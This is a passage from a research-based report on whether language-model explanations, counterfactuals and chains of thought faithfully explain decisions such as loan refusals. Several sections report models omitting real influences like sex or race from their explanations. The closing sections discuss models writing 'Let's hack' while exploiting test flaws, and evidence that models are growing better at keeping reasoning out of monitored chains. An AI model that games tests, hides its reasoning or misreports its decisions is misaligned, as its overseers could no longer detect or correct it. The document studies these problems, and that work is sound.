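| Qwen2.5-14B | 51% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55% | 90% |
| Phi-4-14B | 57% | 72% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 65% | 88% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 67% | 91% |
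| Gemma-4-12B | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 99% |

Gemma-3-12B gave a true reason 88% of the time, but only 23% of its explanations could have led to an approval. The task got harder for every group as the number of reasons increased. The 11 smallest models averaged 89% with one reason, 59% with two, 33% with three and 12% with four or more. The five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 98% with three reasons and 84% with four or more.

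Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. Mayne and colleagues found no such benefit. The most likely explanation is that these four models could work through written rules, while the models Mayne and colleagues tested had to predict their own behaviour. Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% when it did not have access to the rules.

The test behind these figures is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, and following their advice as written led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so these percentages don't show how often real applicants get bad advice. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with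 several reasons had no remedy once the study treated things like citizenship as unchangeable. In those cases, a useful letter would tell the applicant that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether models do that.

A reviewer who checks only whether the stated reasons are true will miss explanations that fail when someone acts on them. Arunkumar V asked three language models to judge whether the reasons were true. They rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly, but their ratings hardly distinguished the ones that worked from the ones that failed. When asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, would rank a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. The most effective remedy in the study was to compute all the reasons from the rules and give them to the model, which brought three small models to an average of 95%.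 An American lender might hesitate to list them all because, according to official guidance on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

### Running the changed input again

Counterfactuals carry over to language models better than feature attribution does because anyone who can run the system can test them. An attribution heat map over 2,000 tokens has no obvious right answer to compare it with. "You would have been approved with an income of €2,100" is a prediction that a regulator can check by changing the income in the file and rerunning the system. The test needs no gradients or list of features, and it works the same way on a scorecard and on a chatbot. It does need a definite outcome, such as approval or refusal, so for a page of generated advice, someone would first have to decide what counts as a different answer.

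The test gives a less clear result for a language model than for a scorecard, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Its software usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model approves the changed application in six runs out of ten, the bank cannot truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved. It has to run the file many times and report the share of approvals. Each run should also start a new conversation, because Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that results shifted when the earlier exchange was kept in the conversation.

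Wording also matters, but only to a limited extent. Mayne and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the income task in 50 wordings, at a raised temperature. The model's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where its answer changed, and 91% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. A failed test is therefore fairly strong evidence that the explanation was wrong. A passed test is weaker evidence if the change was very small, because the smallest change that works lies in or near the unstable band. The bank would do better to find the smallest income that wins approval in nearly every run and wording, even if that is €2,200 rather than €2,100.

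By the time the applicant earns that much, the bank may have replaced the model. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the old model for people who had received a counterfactual from it, or promising them the result by contract if they met the terms within a set period. With a language model, the contract is safer because even the old model might answer differently the next time.

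## Explanations a language model writes about its own answer

When people want to know why a language model gave an answer, they usually ask it. If the model has refused the woman's loan, it might reply that she has been in her job for only eight months and that her debts are high for her income. A regulator could test the explanation "you would have been approved with an income of €2,100" by changing the income in her file and running it through the system again, but the model's reply doesn't specify a change to test. Researchers have therefore had to work out what testable predictions follow from such a reply.

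### How the model produces its reasons

A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces all its text, by predicting one token after another from the text so far. Given the bank's instructions and the woman's file, the model may write "refuse". If the bank then asks why, the model predicts an explanation from that same text plus the refusal and the question, not from a stored record of how it reached the decision. Because it learned from text in which people give reasons for refusing loans, it tends to write reasons of that kind.

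Those reasons may still be true. If the model has learned that lenders worry about short employment, this may have affected both the refusal and the explanation. The model can also draw on its earlier calculations about the same text, so the explanation could partly reflect the real cause. But the model might well write the same sentence if her postcode had caused the refusal, because lenders seldom write that they refused someone because of where they lived.

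Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in their opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model has no information about its own prediction process, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. They add that models tend to agree with their users, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision. For example, if a bank decides thousands of cases without asking for reasons, and reruns a case with a request for reasons only when someone complains, it may be explaining a different decision from the one it made.

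### Convincing and true

Researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility until Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged them to measure the two separately. One of their examples was a system in which a second component learns to write explanations by imitating ones people have written. This training makes the text sound human but doesn't reward the component for describing the model correctly. They thought the worst case might be a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of the prediction.

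Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out several popular ways of measuring faithfulness. People cannot rate it, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the reasons people consider correct does not help either, since a model may reach its answer through bad reasoning. Users' success at a task is also weak evidence. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although the highlights had nothing to do with its reasoning.

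They also found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on three assumptions:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay much the same after a trivial change to the input.
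- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not claim that these assumptions were true. The two-input credit model violates the last one because income and debts interact in it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to find a counterexample to every method, and called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They instead wanted measures of how faithful a method is, which could show that it was faithful enough for one task or one kind of input.

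### Inserted, erased and compared words

In early tests of self-explanations, researchers made small changes to the text given to the model. One test inserted a random word, for example changing "job" to "seasonal job". If the model's answer changed but its explanation did not mention the new word, the explanation had left out something that affected the answer. However, most random words did not change the answer, and some made the sentence odd.

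Another test is to delete the words that the explanation cites and run the model again. If the model still refuses the loan without "eight months" in the file, the stated reason appears false, though it could still be true if there was a second sufficient ground for refusal, as in the public housing case.

Another method computes attribution scores for the answer and again for the explanation, and counts the explanation as faithful if the model relied on the same words for both. This test has the same weaknesses as attribution scores, including their dependence on what replaces a removed word.

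Researchers have also planted misleading hints in questions to check whether a model's explanation mentions a hint that influenced its answer, mainly in studies of reasoning that the model writes before answering. This test only works when the hint affects the answer, which is increasingly uncommon with newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe this as a "vanishing signal problem", in which tests that depend on a model's mistakes become less informative as the model improves. They wanted a test that would still work on a model that makes few mistakes.

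### Guessing the model's next answer

The test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's other answers. If the woman's job tenure really was the reason for the refusal, an observer who knows this should be better at predicting the model's decision on a similar applicant who has ten years in the job.

1. Give the model a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and collect its answer and explanation.
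2. Find a second case in the same dataset that differs from the first in no more than two features.
3. Show a predictor, which is another language model, both cases and the answer to the first. Have it guess the original model's answer to the second.
4. Have the predictor guess again, this time with the explanation.
5. Put the second case to the original model and mark both guesses.

The predictor's instructions are to follow the original model's reasoning even where it would judge the case differently. Mayne and colleagues then calculate the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

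NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 guesses, the explanations removed 9 of the predictor's 30 errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because it removes 3 errors out of 10. A fall from 0.70 to 0.64 gives −0.20, which means the predictor did better without the explanations.

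Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank's customer would open a savings product. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the first six, both cases in a pair came from the dataset, which kept the combinations of features realistic. An older method that changes one feature at a time had produced a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

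The table gives results for ten of the models, averaged over five predictors. The last column shows how often all five guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
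| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to about 37% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Kalyvas and colleagues had found that larger models were better at changing their own verdicts. Here, larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference to the two models Mayne and colleagues tested for this.

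These results are compatible with the 2025 experiments on counterfactuals, also led by Mayne, in which models rarely identified the smallest change that would alter their own answers. An explanation can help with prediction by correctly naming income as important, even if the model cannot identify whether its cut-off is €2,100 or €2,600. A self-explanation may therefore be more useful to someone who wants to understand a refusal than to someone who wants to know how much more they would need to earn.

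### When the explanation points the wrong way

The gain varied widely between subjects, with 42.8% for the diabetes cases but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30.4%, meaning the predictors did much worse with the explanations than without them. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to draw firm conclusions. However, when they tested two models on separate questions about social stereotypes, the gains were also low, at 2.9% and 9.4%. Models may be worse at explaining their answers when some of the possible reasons are embarrassing, as they could easily be for a loan refusal.

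In one dilemma, similar to the trolley problem, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can go straight on, hitting a barrier and killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave much the same explanation and made the same switch. Both models' answers fit a rule of sparing the women, but neither model's explanation included that rule.

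In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced, it predicted that she did not. The explanation had mentioned neither feature. Both changed at once, so the test cannot show which one mattered.

Such cases do not prove that models generally hide their use of race or sex. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead all five predictors when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. They were more likely to do so when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to put the relevant considerations into words. This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor reviewing thousands of files, but an applicant still cannot tell whether her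 own explanation left something out.

The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it, which happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. This figure probably overstates how often the explanation caused the error, because it does not exclude cases where the predictors would have guessed wrongly without it.

Some errors also come from randomness in a model's answers, which no explanation can remove. To estimate the effect, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the gain for a hypothetical predictor that always guessed the most common answer. It would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

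### Whose explanation is it?

A higher score could mean only that any sensible explanation helps a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. If a model has information about itself that other models lack, its own explanations should help the predictor more than the replacements do.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Advantage (points) |
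|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

They did work better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasised her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the researchers gave her a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's new answer correctly when they had that model's own explanation, and wrongly when they had the other model's.

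Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. The Gemma models had it too, even though they write no hidden reasoning to consult afterwards. But in the table, at least 88% of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that was given only the case and the answer. The advantage amounts to at most about one extra correct guess in a hundred.

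Even that advantage can be explained without introspection. A model that has learned to give great weight to short employment will tend to mention it when asked for reasons, and to refuse the next applicant who has just changed jobs. The explanation would then help predict the model's behaviour because both come from the same learned tendency, even if the model had no access to what happened during the decision it was explaining. This may be enough for a regulator who wants to know how the system treats people in general, but a person contesting one refusal needs to know what happened in that case.

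### What the gain leaves out

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The gain is an average, so it cannot guarantee that any particular explanation is true. Their main results come from short descriptions built from tables, with two possible answers, and nobody has settled how to apply the test to a page of free text. They also tested no case in which a model had a clear incentive to conceal its reasons. A model that faces a penalty for admitting to discrimination, for instance, might give much less honest explanations than one classifying patients.

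The test may also give a poor score to a model that explains itself well. If a bank's model follows a rule that anyone would guess, the predictor will be right almost every time without the explanation, so the explanation can add little. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports this effect in an experiment that trained a model to behave more like its own stated rules. Accuracy among predictors who did not see the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which lowered the gain credited to the explanations.

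The benefit also depends on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations improved the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones by only about 5. This removed roughly a third of the weaker predictors' errors and slightly under a quarter of the stronger ones'. Part of the benefit came from fewer predictions that a changed case would get a changed answer, which predictors made too often without an explanation. The weaker ones made this mistake in 30% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved that rate. Today's best models are much stronger than any of the five and might gain even less.

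A predictor may also ignore the explanation. In a different version of the test, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half the chosen cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% given only a task description and the label names. They were solving the task themselves and happened to make many of the same errors as the classifier. For a classifier that recognised dentists, physicians and surgeons from short biographies, predictors scored the same with a useful description of its concept of a dentist ("teeth", "D.D.S.") as with a useless one ("Professor", "Faculty").

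Predictors can ignore an explanation and rely on general knowledge of the task, which weakens any study that reports only their accuracy with explanations. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy without explanations, so a predictor that ignored every explanation would show a gain of zero. If their predictors sometimes ignored the explanations, the true value of the explanations was probably higher than the measured gain. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors and including more cases where the model makes mistakes, because general knowledge of the task helps least in those cases.

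### Can any changed input test an explanation?

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the usual faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models, because all three of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fail. The same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice, so a single run does not reveal a stable reasoning process. Removing a comma can change the output, so inputs that look alike to a person may differ for the model. And when researchers delete the supposedly important words, the model may fill the gaps from general knowledge. Some models still classify a review as positive or negative after every word expressing an opinion is deleted. Unnatural text can also make a model refuse to answer, and invented cases may contain patterns it can exploit.

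These are good reasons to distrust a test that deletes a few words and runs once. They apply less to the test by Mayne and colleagues, who used real cases in natural sentences and measured the effect of randomness. Mayne and colleagues also tried three wordings of the prompt with one model, and the gain varied only from 26% to 30%. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they do not say whether they would accept this kind of test.

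They also concede that the erasure test can provide evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, when the answer stays the same without the words the explanation attributes it to. But this is hard to distinguish from a case where several reasons are each sufficient. They propose no replacement test. They would rather judge explanations by whether people can act on them, for example by treating them as arguments to weigh, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Someone therefore still has to measure faithfulness, even if imperfectly.

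A more basic objection, which also applies to simulatability, is that an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. If people in the woman's part of town change jobs often, "short employment" would predict many of the model's refusals even if the model was actually using postcode. The test can reveal this only if it includes applicants from her area with long employment, or applicants from elsewhere with short employment.

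### What people make of the explanations

The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were all language models, and people seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to guess how GPT-4 would answer yes/no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and then guessed its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with only about 700 guesses in each round. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

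Given the same task, strong language models improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30. Their guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so they are poor substitutes for people. The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question. Some explanations misled them. One volunteer guessed correctly on a question about police officers, then changed to a wrong answer because the explanation of a question about mail carriers had mentioned more dangerous jobs.

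*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares self-explanations with feature attribution. The researchers asked three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5 mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The figures are the percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

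| Explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The most influential words, from attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten in fluent prose by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |

Reasoning that the model wrote before its answer added 18.4 to 24.0 points. Quoting the sentence that mattered most was several times as useful as the explanation the model wrote after answering. The fluent rewriting helped far less than the template, which reads like a form. The results cover only small models, and the answers were usually phrases from the passage, which may favour quotation. But a bank that uses a language model to read application files might do better to quote the paragraph that mattered than to ask the model for a polished letter.

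Fluent reasons can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short arguments for right and wrong answers to 100 common-sense questions. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. They lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44, perhaps because a laboured defence of something obvious makes people doubt it. On the first set, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03, even though ordinary adults can answer these questions without help.

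GPT-4o wrote these arguments on request rather than to explain its own answers, so the experiment shows only how persuasive such text can be. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the task was closer to a bank clerk's: people made decisions with the help of AI predictions, some with explanations from a language model. The explanations made people rely more on the predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction were already using some judgement of their own, since they relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

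If the clerk who reviews the woman's refusal starts by reading the model's well-written reasons, the clerk may do little more than approve it. It would be safer for the clerk to assess the file before reading the model's explanation.

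## Chains of thought as explanations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones. If the bank uses a reasoning model, the chain might go through the woman's income, her debts and her eight months in the job before the model writes "refuse". Unlike an explanation she requests afterwards, the chain can affect the refusal, because it is part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

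*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A late layer cannot send its result back to an early one, but the model can write the result down as a token, which the early layers read on the next pass. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers must therefore go through the written text at some point.

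Developers of reasoning models mostly reward only the final answer, so training puts less pressure on the chain of thought to look respectable. For example, a chain might openly mention a postcode when a letter to the customer would not.

How good an explanation the chain is depends on three questions, which researchers have not always kept apart:

- Is the text used? If it had been different, would the answer have changed?
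- Does it mention what mattered?
- Can a reader detect a given problem from it, such as discrimination or cheating? Researchers call this monitorability.

Suppose the model works out in its chain of thought that the woman's debts are high for her income, and refuses her partly for that reason. Her postcode also counts against her, but the chain doesn't mention it. The chain therefore contributes to the decision but only partly explains it. An auditor reading thousands of the bank's chains might still discover the bias if a few others mention the neighbourhood.

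### Early tests: hidden hints and cut-off chains

Turpin and co-authors ran an influential version of the hint test in 2023, before there were reasoning models. The hint in such tests might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is A, or a set of worked examples that point to one option (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*). A chain fails if the hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention the hint. Turpin and co-authors concluded that chains of thought were systematically unfaithful.

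The same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models use the text at all. They took a model with 175 billion parameters, long since superseded, and collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Then they altered the chains in four ways:

1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
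2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
4. They replaced the whole chain with dots.

One question concerned an imaginary population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original chain correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the planted mistake had clearly affected its answer.

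This dependence varied greatly between tests. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On the easiest set, the model was right 96% of the time with or without it. On algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. But a model can also depend on a chain that barely improves its accuracy. On a set of logic questions, accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on the chain more than they did in any other test except algebra.

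Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the chain made little difference, so the benefit seemed to come from the chain's content. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could more often answer without it. Deciding on a short loan file is probably more like the science questions than the algebra, since a capable model can give a verdict immediately.

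### Hints given to newer models

Chen and co-authors (2025) gave hints to reasoning models. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Chen's team was one of several to report that state-of-the-art models could often produce unfaithful chains. Reasoning models might have been expected to do better, because their training rewards chains that lead to good answers. Chua and Evans found that models trained to reason at greater length mentioned hints more often.

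Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, put the answer in the question's metadata, or marked it with black squares. When a hint changed the model's answer, at least 80% of the chains failed to acknowledge the hint, whichever model, hint or set of questions was used. Nearly all the chains failed to acknowledge the metadata and the squares. A language model judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' reading only 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates are also weak evidence about today's best models, which are far larger.

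The design is artificial, but a loan file could easily contain something similar, such as the remark "seems unreliable to me" in a branch manager's notes. If that remark changed the decision and the chain of thought mentioned only income and debts, the woman would not learn about the manager's opinion and so could not dispute it.

### Contradictions without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs in which the second question reverses the first, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Fifteen models answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

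Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked two questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina, 200 times each. When asked whether the river was further south, it answered no 99% of the time, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it answered no 63% of the time, often arguing that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents. The two "no" answers contradict each other, but each chain of thought looks reasonable by itself, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

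The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. Newer models have since replaced all the models in this selection.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
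| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with short reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse at its maximum reasoning length, because it sometimes made up reasons for an answer when it had previously said it lacked the information.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern post-hoc rationalization: the model leans towards an answer and then writes reasons for it. They admit that the cause could be different, since reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, but they could partly detect the lean inside the models before the reasoning began. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test measures only consistency, so a model that marked down a postcode every time and never mentioned it would pass.

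### Incomplete, or unfaithful?

Barez and co-authors argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not explainability. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez's group accepted that chains are useful for communication and for catching bad behaviour. But they thought it unsafe to rely on chains alone, because a chain may be unfaithful. They wanted extra verification and methods that test whether the reasons in a chain match causes inside the model.

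Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint tests, the source of much of this distrust, do not distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A transformer performs a great many operations simultaneously, so any readable account must leave most of them out. A chain that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. The two researchers support this with three experiments on their small models.

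The first experiment replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the models were using a good number of these chains. The second experiment sampled many chains for the same question. With 16 chains, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging the professor at least once, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra chains hardly helped for hints in metadata or black squares. The third experiment traced the hint's effect and showed that part of it could pass through a chain that never mentioned the hint.

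The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the woman much. She gets one chain, not 16, and a postcode on a form seems more like metadata than like a professor's advice. The third experiment also suggests how a chain could mislead her without containing a false sentence. The manager's note might lead the model to focus on her debts, and the passage about debts might then lead to the refusal. She could spend months paying off the debts while the note stayed in her file. The finding about repeated sampling is more useful to an auditor, who can easily run a file 16 times and read all the chains.

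### When a task can't be done without the chain

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agree that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they can still be valuable for safety. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their chains, and an automated monitor that detects such a sentence can stop the action or alert a person.

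The paper gives two reasons why this might work. The weaker reason, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though training could remove this habit. The stronger reason, necessity, is that if a task is too hard to do without written steps, some of the real reasoning has to be in the text. People can usually read that reasoning because models learned to write from human language. The paper expects many of the most serious dangers, such as planned sabotage, to require reasoning this difficult, but it acknowledges that the incriminating part might still be missing from the chain.

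Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found cases where it was missing. They do not expect a chain to record everything, only the key factors, which partly answers Zaman and Srivastava's objection. To find out how often a factor must have mattered, they run the model many times with the factor in the file and many times without it:

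R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives a certain answer with the factor present, and p₀ is how often it does so without it. If the bank's model refuses the woman in 60% of runs with her postcode and 45% of runs without it, then R = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so the postcode must have influenced at least a quarter of the refusals. If 5% of the chains of thought for those refusals cite the postcode, the monitorability score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, where 1 is a pass.

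They also needed to show that the chain was necessary. They counted it as necessary if the model gave the same answer less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately. On a hard medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met this condition, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned these influences. The researchers report such failures in four open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families.

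A chain can be necessary for one part of a task and not for another. A model might have to write down the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single step that it doesn't write down. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to show up reliably only if the model needs many consecutive steps to reason about it. Counting a postcode against someone doesn't take many steps, so by this reasoning the chain wouldn't reliably show it.

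Their definition is also nearly impossible to meet for a loan decision, because there are only two possible outcomes, and a model without a chain will often refuse by chance or by default. The argument from necessity concerns long, difficult plans and gives little support to the chain behind a routine refusal. The method can show a regulator that the postcode influenced a quarter of refusals, but not which ones, so the woman can't use it to find out whether hers was affected.

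Success in monitoring can therefore make chains of thought seem to explain more than they do. Bürger and colleagues distinguish three things a monitor may look for: what the model did, what steps it took, and what influenced it. Earlier researchers found that monitors very reliably spotted cheating on coding tasks, which concerns what the model did. The woman is asking what influenced the model, and the failures on the diagnosis task also concerned influence.

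### Monitorability in 2026

OpenAI's research at the end of 2025 was fairly reassuring. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI added that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their chains contained.

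By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that threaten monitoring, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the chain says. The first improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity, which means the model predicted text better before its later training. The second could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

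This is awkward because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. As a model improved, it would need the written steps for fewer tasks, even if developers never trained it to hide anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. According to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

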